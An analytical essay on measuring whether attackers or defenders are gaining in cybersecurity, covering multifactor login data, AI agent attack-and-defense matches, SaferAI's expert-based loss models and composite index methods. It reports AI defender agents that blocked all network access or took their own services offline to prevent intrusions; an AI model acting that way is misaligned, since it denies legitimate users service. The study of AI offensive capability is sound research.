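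Which row of the table applies depends on the kind of attack. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of victims adds little to its cost, as with mass phishing emails. Scalable attackers can try everybody, so random targeting describes them fairly well. Attackers who must spend effort on each victim need to choose their victims well, and *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that such attacks work only where a few people have very valuable accounts and attackers can see who they are. If some of the unprotected 2% belong to such people, the average understates the danger.

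AI could change which row applies. Murphy and Stone include identifying targets among the jobs that used to require skilled humans. If AI does that job cheaply, success rates could rise toward 10% while the adoption figure stays at 98%.

### How well login protection works

Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft compared business accounts with and without multifactor authentication (two or more proofs of identity) on the company's login service between April and September 2022. Victims often don't report break-ins, so the researchers combined specialists' reviews of suspicious accounts with a random sample of all accounts to estimate the totals. They estimated a compromise rate of 1.0071% without multifactor authentication and 0.0079% with it, a reduction of 99.22%.

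Those rates include accounts that nobody attacked, so they are not success probabilities per attempt. The comparison also wasn't randomized. Organizations that turn on multifactor authentication probably take other precautions too, which may account for some of the difference.

A second sample, from Meyer and colleagues, is more relevant to the scorecard. It covers 7,861 accounts with multifactor authentication on which attackers had tried a leaked password. The attackers got in 1.44% of the time overall, 1.66% when the second factor was a text message and just under 1% when it was Microsoft's app. A fake website can trick people into handing over a texted code, so these results don't measure the phishing-resistant methods on the scorecard, which should do better.

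Using the 99.22% reduction in the invented example lowers the success rate on protected accounts from 0.5% to 0.078%. Under random targeting, the same eight-point rise in adoption then cuts the average success rate by 74% instead of 52%, so the benefit of that rise depends on how often the protection fails.

According to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), multifactor authentication can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. But Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* reports that more than 97% of such attacks are attempts to guess passwords. A defense that stopped every password guess and only two-thirds of the other attacks would block 99% overall, yet a skilled attacker using other methods would still succeed a third of the time. The article also reports that many organizations leave gaps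 in coverage, especially for accounts used by software rather than people.

Attackers can still succeed when a defense has nearly complete coverage. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports 99.97% coverage with phishing-resistant methods inside the company, but warns that the most serious failures usually come from several gaps that an attacker can link together, and rarely from a single missing control.

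### AI attackers against AI defenders

The most direct way to compare success probabilities is to have attackers and defenders compete over the same machines. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) reports 23 such matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practicing hacking. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, both running Claude Sonnet 4.

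Balassone and colleagues found that defenders patched at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while attackers gained access in 28.3%, a statistically significant difference ($p=0.019$). The difference was no longer significant when defenders also had to keep their services running ($p=0.81$), or to keep them running and prevent every intrusion ($p=0.21$). The match records allow two further definitions of defensive success.

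| What counts as success | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: gain access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defense: no intrusion | 33 | 71.7% |
| Defense: patch at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defense: full service and no intrusion, patched or not | 18 | 39.1% |
| Defense: patch a flaw and keep full service | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defense: patch a flaw, keep full service, no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% |

For the same matches, defense is well ahead by some of these definitions and behind by others. A defender can patch a flaw and still suffer a break-in. In eight of the 13 intrusions, the defender patched at least one flaw during the match, but too late or in the wrong place. Defenders also often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, which took their own services offline.

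The strictest definition counts 11 machines as defensive failures because their defenders hadn't patched anything, even though the machines stayed online and nobody broke into them. An owner would probably be happy with that outcome. But some of those machines may have survived only because the attacker was incompetent, so they are poor evidence of defensive skill. The right definition depends on whether the scorecard is meant to track the safety of machines or the ability of defenders.

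The sample is too small to support Balassone and colleagues' description of the stricter comparisons as near-parity. The 95% confidence interval for the attackers' lead over defenders who patched and kept full service runs from −14 to +22 percentage points, so either side could have a substantial advantage. Both teams in a match also worked on identical machines, so the 46 teams were not 46 independent trials.

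The time limit probably hurt attackers most in the later steps. Of the 13 attackers that gained access, six captured the first flag, a file that proves control of a user's account, and one of those six then took over the whole machine. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. The agents sometimes needed human help, and Balassone and colleagues tested only one model, on Linux machines.

### Stronger models and whole networks

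In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave a stronger attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, an hour to capture flags across simulated company networks. They compared undefended networks with networks where AI defenders protected one machine or all of them.

| Network | No defender | One machine defended | All machines defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
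| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Defending one machine in the large network barely helped, because the attacker could use other machines with the same weakness. This is an example of the case in the bottom row of the targeting table, where an attacker that can find the undefended machines loses little when a defender protects a few others.

The zeros overstate how well the defenders did. On the larger network, the defenders set firewall rules that made every server unreachable, which prevented theft but also blocked legitimate use. This would count as a failure under Balassone and colleagues' stricter definitions. Each result also appears to come from a single session, which is a weak basis for a probability when identical attacks can succeed or fail by luck.

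Results were mixed on a more realistic corporate network, even though the defender had a 30-minute head start, full knowledge of the network and administrators' passwords. Opus 4.6 as defender reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%. A smaller model, which had matched Opus in defending the simpler networks, lost 11 of 13 machines, which was no better than having no defender.

In contests between AI agents, an attacker's success rate reflects the defender it faced as well as its own strength. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports a tournament of more than 18,000 battles in which the outcome depended on which attacker met which defender. The tournament also scored defenders on whether they still answered ordinary requests helpfully, so an agent couldn't win just by refusing everything.

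### How many try, and how much they damage

The number of accounts broken into can rise even as attackers' success rate falls. In the invented scorecard, a million random attempts at the start produce 14,500 break-ins, a success rate of 1.45%. Over the next two years, defenders cut that rate by about half, to 0.69%. If AI triples the number of attempts over the same period, three million attempts produce 20,700 break-ins, 43% more than at the start.

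Conversely, a high success rate leads to little damage if hardly anyone attacks. In a digest of its annual *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2026) notes that two models completed a 32-step attack in a laboratory without human help, but that the volume of AI-run attacks in the real world remains low. People still direct most complex intrusions.

Success probability also doesn't measure the size of the harm. A 1% chance of reading one person's email scores the same as a 1% chance of shutting down a hospital. If better defenses drive out petty thieves and leave only the most capable groups, as Healey and Jain suspect, the average success rate could halve while the damage from each success triples. With the number of attempts unchanged, total damage would rise by 50%.

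## Turning benchmark scores into expected losses

Multiplying attackers' success rate by the number of attempts and by the damage per success gives an expected annual loss:

$$\text{loss}=\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times\text{success probability}\times\text{damage per success}$$

The result is in dollars per year. A better hacking model might raise all four factors, and wider use of passkeys might lower the third. As with cost per success, the scorecard's own figures don't show by how much. SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, has asked experts to estimate the effect of better models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, which SaferAI applied to nine kinds of cyberattack in December 2025. This is the fullest published attempt to connect benchmark scores with losses.

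### A trial on one step

SaferAI first tried the idea on one step of one attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts about a criminal group whose attack on a large American company depends on developing and deploying malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of completing that step without AI at 25%.

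The experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark built from hacking competitions. The fastest human team took seven minutes on the easiest task and five and a half hours on the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest its AI model could solve. Their estimates were 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench.

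These figures come from only five experts. SaferAI invited 20, seven completed the exercise, and the researchers excluded two of those for misreading the question. The experts worked in two groups. For a task that took the fastest humans about four hours, the final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60% in one group and 33% and 33% in the other. The average, 48%, is not close to any of the five estimates.

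The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. The second group thought that real malware development is messier than neat, isolated competition puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Adding more experts would make the average steadier but wouldn't settle which group is right. Murray and colleagues therefore recommend studies that measure people's performance with and without AI, and say that building more puzzle benchmarks won't help.

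Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time, because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

### From one step to a yearly loss

SaferAI began its December study by choosing scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The scenarios range from an amateur redirecting a company's invoices to a state agency stealing weapons designs. For each one, SaferAI estimated the four factors assuming attackers get no help from AI.

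The scenario with the most published detail concerns gangs of about ten people who hold firms with 75 to 250 employees to ransom. SaferAI estimated that there are roughly ten such gangs. It started from about 700 criminal groups that rent ransomware from larger ones and assumed that 200 of them are the right size, that 40% of those target firms of this size, that 40% of the remaining groups both lock and steal data, and that 29% of the groups still remaining get in through software flaws.

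| Factor, without AI | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of success per attempt | – | 6.4% | – |
| Damage per success | $350,000 | $815,000 | $1.9m |

The 6.4% success rate is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, each between 50% and 90%. Multiplying the best guesses gives an expected loss of a little over $100 million a year. With the success rate unchanged, the low values give $1.7 million and the high values give $2.4 billion.

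That range is too wide, since the number of gangs, their attempts and the damage would rarely all be at their lowest or highest at once. SaferAI combined the estimates by simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range that an expert considers plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The spread of the products shows how uncertain the expected loss is. Each round uses only one expert's ranges, so a pessimistic expert's estimates for some factors are not mixed with an optimistic expert's estimates for others.

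To estimate the effect of AI, SaferAI asked experts to estimate the factors again, assuming that attackers had unrestricted use of a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench and from BountyBench, the benchmark of real flaws with bounties attached. The ransomware scenario had ten factors and five difficulty levels, so each expert made 50 estimates and then revised them after a discussion. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine took part. According to its post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

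A model like this can weigh attackers' gains against defenders' gains. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the chance of getting into a firm's network from 60% to 75%, the expected loss would be 2.5 times as high. A defense that cut the attacker's chance of spreading through the network from 65% to 26% would cancel the increase. But SaferAI's models hold defenses constant as AI improves, so they estimate only how much more dangerous attackers would become to today's firms, not which side is gaining.

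### What the nine models found

With the AI of late 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most in the scenario where an amateur sends deceptive emails. It fell in the other two, which were espionage by a leading state agency and ransomware against large companies.

The simulated experts explained the falls by saying that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. That may be true, but the falls also came partly from the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of gangs, SaferAI used a distribution whose mean is

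$$\mu=\frac{a+4m+b}{6}$$

where $a$ is the minimum, $m$ the most likely value and $b$ the maximum. If we treat the range for the number of gangs as running from 1 to 40, with 10 most likely, the mean is 13.5. Now let a simulated expert raise the most likely number to 11 but give a narrow range of 9 to 13. The mean drops to 11, although the expert thinks AI will bring in more gangs. The two falls are therefore weak evidence that AI makes those attackers less effective.

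For the ransomware scenario, SaferAI could compare the simulated experts with the human ones. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be much too low.

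The human experts also disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, so an estimate of 60% can rise by at most two-thirds, while an estimate of the number of criminal gangs has no such limit. Experts can therefore agree fairly well on every step of an attack and still disagree widely about the yearly loss.

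Some factors had no suitable benchmark. SaferAI used Cybench to estimate the size of the ransom and the chance that a victim pays, reasoning that the benchmark's cryptography tasks indicate how well a gang can encrypt data. Many of the experts found it hard to relate those tasks to ransom negotiations. SaferAI advises against using its figures directly for decisions without further validation, but thinks they can help set priorities.

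### Benchmark inputs that aged within a year

SaferAI ran its latest simulations in October 2025, using Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55% as the best Cybench score. Cybench was also the offensive test in the July 2026 cost study by Kassianik and colleagues, where GPT-5.5 scored 94.1%.

The two tests differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was scored on 37 tasks, while Kassianik and colleagues used 39 tasks, allowed up to three answers per run and capped spending. These differences can easily move a score by several points, but they probably don't account for most of a 39-point gap.

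SaferAI's own conversion rule shows how much the change matters. SaferAI ranked 42 Cybench tasks by difficulty and used ten of them as reference points for its estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 tasks, so SaferAI treated it as able to solve the 20 easiest, and the hardest reference task among those was number 19. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of 39 tasks, the equivalent of 36.7. If we count the three missing tasks as failures, as SaferAI did with Claude's missing ones, GPT-5.5 reaches number 35, the second-hardest reference task. If we apply 94.1% to all 42 tasks, it reaches number 38, the hardest. SaferAI had used number 38 to represent a hypothetical future model that had exhausted the benchmark, and GPT-5.5 roughly matched that model nine months later.

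GPT-5.5's Cybench score doesn't put it at the top of SaferAI's loss estimates, because the expected loss in the ransomware scenario depended much more on BountyBench. The best BountyBench score available to SaferAI was 12.5%, from an agent that found five flaws. The public results did not include newer models, so SaferAI thought it was probably underestimating current AI.

SaferAI also had to improvise to place that agent on a scale of difficulty. It had ranked 47 flaws from easiest to hardest, and the agent had found numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so SaferAI modeled the agent as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, even though it had found five flaws, three of them ranked well beyond 14. No rule is obviously correct here, and a different one would have given a different estimated loss in dollars.

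The experts have already given estimates for each level of difficulty, so when scores rise, an analyst only has to look up a higher level. Once models can solve the hardest reference task, however, further progress no longer changes the estimates, and somebody has to find a harder benchmark and ask the experts again.

SaferAI says it is working on adding other evidence, including tests on simulated networks and records of real incidents. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a July paper that applies the same method to setting limits on AI risk, already uses both for cyberattacks. It also tries the method on biological weapons but finds too little evidence to support a number.

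### Checking the estimates against recorded losses

An advantage of dollar estimates is that people can compare them with actual losses. SaferAI has not yet properly tested its models against incident data, but it did make one rough check. In its no-AI baseline for the ransomware scenario, the ten gangs collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaled up to all ransomware attackers, that would be about $600 million. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million.

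The agreement is encouraging but limited. The check covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the damage in this scenario, and not the cost of recovery, which makes up the rest. And because it tests only the baseline, we can't use it to judge whether the experts are right about the effect of AI.

Trends in recorded losses are hard to interpret. Cyentia reports that the median loss per incident has risen about fifteenfold since 2008. Chainalysis found that ransomware revenue fell by 35% in 2024, even though the number of victims rose. The FBI recorded higher losses but fewer complaints.

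These findings are compatible because they measure different things. Ransomware revenue is the money criminals receive. SaferAI assumes that 30% of victims pay, that the average ransom is $550,000, and that recovery costs every victim $650,000. If the share who pay fell to 18% while the number of victims rose by 10%, revenue would fall by 34%, but victims' total losses would rise by 1%. A scorecard that listed ransomware revenue would show a clear improvement for defenders even though their losses had hardly changed.

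The FBI's figures depend on who complains. When people who lose small sums stop reporting them, the number of complaints falls and the average loss per complaint rises, with little effect on the total. A company might also leave a large loss unreported to protect its reputation.

Surveys have their own biases, as SaferAI found when it looked for the average ransom. Coveware, which handles ransomware cases, gave an average of about $550,000 for early 2025, while the security company CrowdStrike gave $2.73 million for 2024. Chainalysis and Coveware both estimated that about 30% of victims pay, but a survey by the security company Sophos suggested at least 56%. SaferAI suspects the Sophos figure is higher because the survey asked each firm about its most significant attack. A firm that suffered attacks costing $10,000, $50,000 and $600,000 would report $600,000, although its average was $220,000.

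Losses can also grow because there is more to lose. In the invented scorecard, annual losses rose from $10 billion to $12 billion. If the value of business done online grew by 30% over the same two years, losses per dollar of business fell by about 8%, even though the rise in total losses looks like a gain for attackers. Part of Cyentia's fifteenfold rise must come from inflation and firms' greater dependence on their computers. Dividing losses by the size of the exposed economy helps, but analysts can measure exposure by revenue, accounts or stored records, which may grow at different rates.

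### When one event dominates the total

Cyber losses have a heavy tail, meaning a few rare incidents account for a large part of the total. The mean and the median can therefore behave very differently.

In an economy with 100 incidents a year that cost $100,000 each, the yearly total is $10 million, and the mean and median are both $100,000. If another incident one year costs $1 billion, the mean rises to $10 million while the median remains $100,000. The median describes the typical victim well, but it leaves out nearly all the money lost that year.

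Suppose the billion-dollar incident has a 10% chance of happening each year. The expected annual loss is then $110 million, but in nine years out of ten the recorded loss is only $10 million, and there is a 35% chance that a whole decade passes without a large incident. In most years, an accurate model would therefore look eleven times too pessimistic. If AI doubled the yearly chance to 20%, the expected loss would rise to $210 million, but most years would look the same as before. Loss data can therefore be slow to show the changes that matter most.

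The heavy tail also affects SaferAI's inputs. SaferAI needed a mean ransom for firms of the relevant size, but it had a typical figure of $106,000, which it took to be a median. In an earlier survey, the mean ransom demand was about five times the median, so SaferAI multiplied its figure by that ratio and got $550,000. The ratio came from demands in a different year, and one or two enormous demands could have changed it substantially.

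The distribution that SaferAI fitted to damage has a maximum, so it can't produce a loss larger than the experts had in mind. SaferAI acknowledges that experts find extreme events hard to estimate and that modeling such events separately would probably be more accurate. It adds that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses exceed some amount.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a July 2026 report by Halstead and Righetti, addresses extreme events directly. A worm is a program that spreads between computers by itself, as WannaCry did. Halstead and Righetti asked experts what would happen if AI that helps attackers develop data-damaging worms became widely available. The median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of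 billions of dollars. The sample was small, and GovAI says all the estimates are highly uncertain. But the two figures together are more useful than an expected loss alone, because they separate a higher risk of disaster from a general increase in damage.

Some disasters have no record to learn from. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarizes a report by van der Merwe on one example, catastrophic attacks on the US power grid. Such an attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, around 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Any estimate of its likelihood therefore has to come from reasoning about how it could happen.

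### Judgment inside a precise number

In the comments on SaferAI's post, Fabien argued that SaferAI would do better to show experts a new AI model and ask them directly how much annual damage they expect. Experts may agree on many narrow questions and still disagree about the total. If SaferAI collects only the narrow answers and supplies the formula itself, Fabien wrote, it "hides the massive uncertainty" in a model that most experts would reject.

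Fabien worried most about what the formula omits. If attacks become very profitable, many more people may attempt them. If losses grow, firms will spend more on defense and governments may step in. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Any of these could change the answer severalfold, and an expert who estimates total losses directly can account for them, at least roughly.

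SaferAI treats the factors as independent, which can cause errors even if defenders don't react. If an expert thinks AI is equally likely to give attackers no help or to quadruple the number of gangs and triple their success rate, then on average the number of gangs rises 2.5-fold and the success rate doubles. Multiplying these averages gives a fivefold rise in losses. But in the expert's two scenarios, losses either stay the same or rise to 12 times their current level, which averages to 6.5 times. Defenders' reactions would push the error the other way, because firms would improve their protection in the scenario where attacks had multiplied.

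SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. When asked a broad question, they may silently imagine different attackers and victims, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about AI or about the scenario. SaferAI also cited older research in which breaking a question into parts improved the estimates, but noted that this may not carry over to its own models. Breaking a model into parts can also show where the risk comes from. In the ransomware scenario, gaining administrator privileges was a bigger obstacle than spreading through the network for gangs without AI, but a smaller one for gangs with the AI of late 2025. Defenders could use that to decide what to protect first.

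The pilot supports SaferAI on this point. Because the question was narrow, the researchers could trace the gap between 33% and 60% to a specific disagreement about what competition puzzles measure. A well-designed experiment could help resolve that disagreement. If the same experts had given only a yearly loss in dollars, the cause of the gap would have been much harder to find.

SaferAI's favorite precedent is a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission partly rejected the study's findings in 1979, but the study had correctly identified apparently minor faults as a major source of risk, and the Three Mile Island accident that year developed from such faults. Fabien thought the comparison was weak because the nuclear case relies much more on modeling. Unlike pump failures, criminal attacks also become more common when they pay better.

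Jakub Krys, who answered for SaferAI, agreed that the models' biggest drawback at the moment is probably that they are static, but doubted that direct estimates would account for attackers' reactions any better. SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to find where its formula is unrealistic. So far it has lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

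## Normalization and weights in a composite index

A composite index is one number computed from several indicators. SaferAI's loss model also combines many inputs, but it needs a theory of how an attack causes harm. A composite index needs no such theory, so it is much easier to build, but its result can depend heavily on arbitrary choices.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes ten steps for building an index, five of which matter most here. The builder selects indicators that fit a definition of what is being measured, normalizes them (rescales them to a shared numerical range), weights them, aggregates them into one number, and tests how much the result depends on these choices. The handbook contrasts newer indices with gross domestic product, whose weights reflect relative prices. An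 offense-defense index has no such prices to use as weights, because nobody trades days of exploitation time for points of login coverage.

### Three ways to rescale the invented scorecard

Common normalization methods include min-max scaling, z-scores and the ratio to a base year:

$$I=\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}},\qquad z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad r=\frac{x_t}{x_0}$$

Min-max scaling places a value within a range, so the bottom becomes 0 and the top becomes 1. A z-score is the distance from the mean $\mu$ in standard deviations $\sigma$. A base-year ratio divides each year's value by the base year's. When a rise in an indicator favors attackers, we reverse the sign of the change or invert the ratio so that higher numbers always favor defense.

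The invented scorecard covers only two years, too few for min-max scaling or z-scores to add anything. Min-max scaling moves every line between 0 and 1 if the range comes from the data, and z-scores move every line between −1 and +1. Both methods then only count lines, with one for defense and three for offense.

To do better, the analyst needs numbers from elsewhere. Suppose the min-max ranges are 0 to 100% for both the login and benchmark percentages, 0 to 60 days for the indicator measured in days, and $0 to $20 billion for the one measured in dollars. Suppose also that the standard deviations over the previous decade were 2 percentage points for logins, 15 percentage points for the benchmark, 20 days, and $4 billion.

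| Indicator (invented data) | Change, min-max | Change, z-score | Ratio to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with phishing-resistant login | +0.08 | +4.0 | 1.09 |
| Best AI score on an offensive benchmark | −0.15 | −1.0 | 0.67 |
| Median time to exploit | −0.40 | −1.2 | 0.20 |
| Reported annual losses | −0.10 | −0.5 | 0.83 |
| Average | −0.14 | +0.33 | 0.70 |

Offense gained according to the min-max average and the ratios, but defense gained according to the z-scores. Login coverage had varied little in the past, so a rise of eight points is four standard deviations. A z-score measures how unusual a change is, which may have little to do with how much it matters.

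The other two verdicts also depend on how the measures are scaled. If the login range runs from 90% to 100%, the login gain becomes 0.8 and the min-max average turns slightly positive. If we describe logins by the share of accounts still exposed, which fell from 10% to 2%, the login ratio becomes 5 and the average ratio rises from 0.70 to 1.68, a large gain for defense. If we then use the final year as the base, with the same data and weights, the first year scores 1.98 and the final year scores 1, so defense seems to have lost about half its strength.

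Some index builders transform an indicator before normalizing it. The UN's Technology Achievement Index takes logarithms of telephone and electricity use, so further growth counts for less at high levels. Log-odds, which reversed the comparison between logins and benchmark scores, make further growth count for more when a share is near 100%.

Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, points out that adding another year of data can change the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, which makes indices normalized with them unsuitable for comparisons over time. Fixed reference values avoid this problem, but someone has to choose them.

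Ranking the years avoids the choice of range, but comparisons between years can then contradict each other. Welsch gives an example with three pollutants, whose levels are 2, 6 and 3 in the first period, 4, 4 and 4 in the second, and 1, 5 and 5 in the third. Two of the three get worse between the first and second periods, and two get worse between the second and third. Yet two are lower in the third period than in the first. A scorecard that counted lines each year could likewise show defense losing twice in a row, even though defense comes out ahead when the last year is compared directly with the first.

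### Averages that change with the units

Averaging the raw numbers is worse than any of these methods. Suppose that in situation X an attack costs $1,000 and defenders have ten days before exploitation, while in situation Y it costs $2,000 and they have four days. Higher values on both measures favor defense.

| Average of cost and days | X | Y | Better for defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, cost in dollars | 505 | 1,002 | Y |
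| Arithmetic, cost in thousands of dollars | 5.5 | 3 | X |
| Geometric, cost in dollars | 100 | 89.4 | X |
| Geometric, cost in thousands of dollars | 3.16 | 2.83 | X |

When cost is measured in dollars, the arithmetic mean of cost and days favors Y, because the days hardly affect it. When cost is measured in thousands of dollars, the days dominate and the mean favors X. The geometric mean, which is the square root of cost times days, favors X by 12% in either unit, because changing the unit multiplies X's and Y's scores by the same number.

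Changing a unit can reverse the direction in which an arithmetic mean moves. Welsch shows this with real Dutch data on two kinds of pollution, acidification and eutrophication (an excess of plant nutrients), averaging the two for 1980 and for 1985. The arithmetic mean falls from 258 to 255 if eutrophication is measured in phosphorus equivalents, but rises from 1,635 to 1,650 if it is measured in nitrogen equivalents. The geometric mean falls in both cases.

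Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which indices avoid such reversals. They call an index meaningful if no permitted change of units can alter its ranking of two situations. For positive quantities on ratio scales whose units can change independently, such as dollars and days, a weighted geometric mean is meaningful but an arithmetic mean is not. The arithmetic mean is meaningful for interval scales if any change of unit applies equally to all the indicators. If the unit and zero of each interval scale can change independently, the only meaningful ranking depends on a single indicator. The same is true when an index mixes such an interval scale with a ratio scale, as some water quality indices do with temperature and the mass of pollutants.

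Time to exploit is hard to include in a geometric mean, which needs positive numbers, because Mandiant's latest estimate is −7 days. A value of zero would make the whole index zero, no matter how expensive attacks had become. Adding a constant to every value would remove the negative numbers, but it can change which one scores better. With 30 days added to both windows, X scores the square root of 40,000 and Y the square root of 68,000, so Y is now better.

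Percentages are also a problem, because switching from the share of accounts protected to the share exposed isn't a change of unit. With only the login and benchmark lines, the geometric mean of the ratios favors offense if we use the protected share and defense if we use the exposed share. Ebert and Welsch's result protects an index against changes of unit, but doesn't settle what to measure.

### Weights as exchange rates

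Most composite indices are weighted arithmetic means of normalized indicators:

$$y=w_1I_1+w_2I_2+\cdots+w_kI_k$$

In this formula, the ratio $w_1/w_2$ is how much $I_2$ has to rise to make up for a one-unit fall in $I_1$. This makes $w_1$ part of an exchange rate, although people usually think of it as the importance of the first indicator.

With the min-max ranges above and equal weights, a percentage point of login coverage is worth 0.01 on the normalized scale and $1 billion of losses is worth 0.05, so five more points of coverage cancel $1 billion of extra losses. If the builder widens the range for losses from $20 billion to $100 billion, one point cancels the same $1 billion. Losses now matter a fifth as much, even though the weights are still equal. Choosing a range is therefore a way of choosing a weight, but it attracts much less attention.

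In a geometric mean, the weights set how proportional changes in one indicator trade off against proportional changes in another. With equal weights, doubling the cost of an attack offsets halving the time before exploitation.

### Stated weights and actual influence

An indicator's weight can also differ greatly from its influence on the final ranking. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who scores faculty members by an equally weighted average of publications, teaching and administrative work. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of either of the others, publications account for 78% of the variation in the final score, and teaching and administration for 11% each.

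Giving teaching, administration and publications the same variance doesn't fully solve the problem. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each is almost three times as strongly associated with the final score as publications are, because each also carries part of the other's effect.

To measure influence in real indices, Paruolo and colleagues use the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if one indicator were held fixed:

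$$S_i=\frac{V\big(E(y\mid x_i)\big)}{V(y)}$$

The 2009 Human Development Index gave life expectancy a weight of 33% and school enrollment 11%, but the two had almost the same influence (0.80 and 0.81). In the Sustainable Society Index, two groups of indicators each had a weight of 30%, but one had an influence of 0.64 and the other 0.06. Adjusting the weights often can't fix such a mismatch, because the correlations in the data may mean that no set of positive weights produces the intended balance.

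### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are the most common choice. They are easy to explain, and nobody can tune them to get a preferred result. But the OECD handbook warns that they may hide a lack of evidence about what matters, and they can count the same thing twice. In an index of firms' readiness for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. The two may still measure different things, so the handbook doesn't conclude that either should get less weight.

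Experts can set weights by dividing a budget of points, such as 100, among the indicators. This uses knowledge that isn't in the data and makes their judgment visible. According to the handbook, the task becomes too demanding with more than 10 to 12 indicators. Experts also tend to allocate points by importance, while the formula uses the points as exchange rates between indicators. It would be better to ask them how much additional login coverage would make up for $1 billion of losses, though many would probably decline to answer.

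Statistical methods derive weights from the data. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the combination of indicators that captures the most variation. It needs no panel of experts and can reveal overlapping indicators. But indicators that move together aren't necessarily important, and the method gives little weight to one that moves independently. The result would be worse on the invented scorecard, where login coverage improved while the other three lines deteriorated. The main component would give logins the opposite sign from the rest, so better protection would count against defense.

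Outcome-based weights come from a regression that estimates how well each indicator predicts harm, such as losses per firm. This is the most attractive option in principle because it ties the index to something people care about. But it needs many comparable cases and a trustworthy measure of harm, and a national scorecard with ten yearly values has neither. A common cause can also distort the estimates. For example, rich firms may have both better login security and larger losses, so the regression could make good login security look harmful. Finally, the scorecard would have to exclude losses, since losses can't be used to predict themselves.

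The handbook regards all weights as value judgments, whatever method produces them. For outcome-based weights, much of the judgment lies in choosing the outcome.

### Whether logins can make up for losses

Compensation is how much a good score on one indicator offsets a bad score on another. Suppose one country scores 0.9 on logins and 0.1 on losses, where a higher score means smaller losses, and another scores 0.5 on both.

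| Rule | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Geometric mean | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Lowest score | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The arithmetic mean lets a high score fully offset a low one, the geometric mean lets it do so partly, and using the lowest score allows no offset. The choice also affects which score a government would want to raise. For a country with a login score of 0.9 and a loss score of 0.1, raising either score by 0.1 increases the arithmetic mean by the same amount. Under the geometric mean, raising the loss score by 0.1 takes the country's index from 0.30 to 0.42, while raising the login score by 0.1 takes it only to 0.32.

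If the index is meant to measure how much harm attackers do, better logins shouldn't offset higher losses. People want better logins because they reduce losses, and any reduction they achieved is already in the loss figure. The handbook makes a similar point about innovation indices, which often mix research spending with the new products that result from it. It says that only the products belong in an index meant to measure performance.

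The case for compensation is stronger if the index is a forecast. Losses appear late, so this year's rise in login coverage may reduce next year's losses. But the exchange rate between coverage and losses should then come from an estimate of that effect, which equal weights are unlikely to match.

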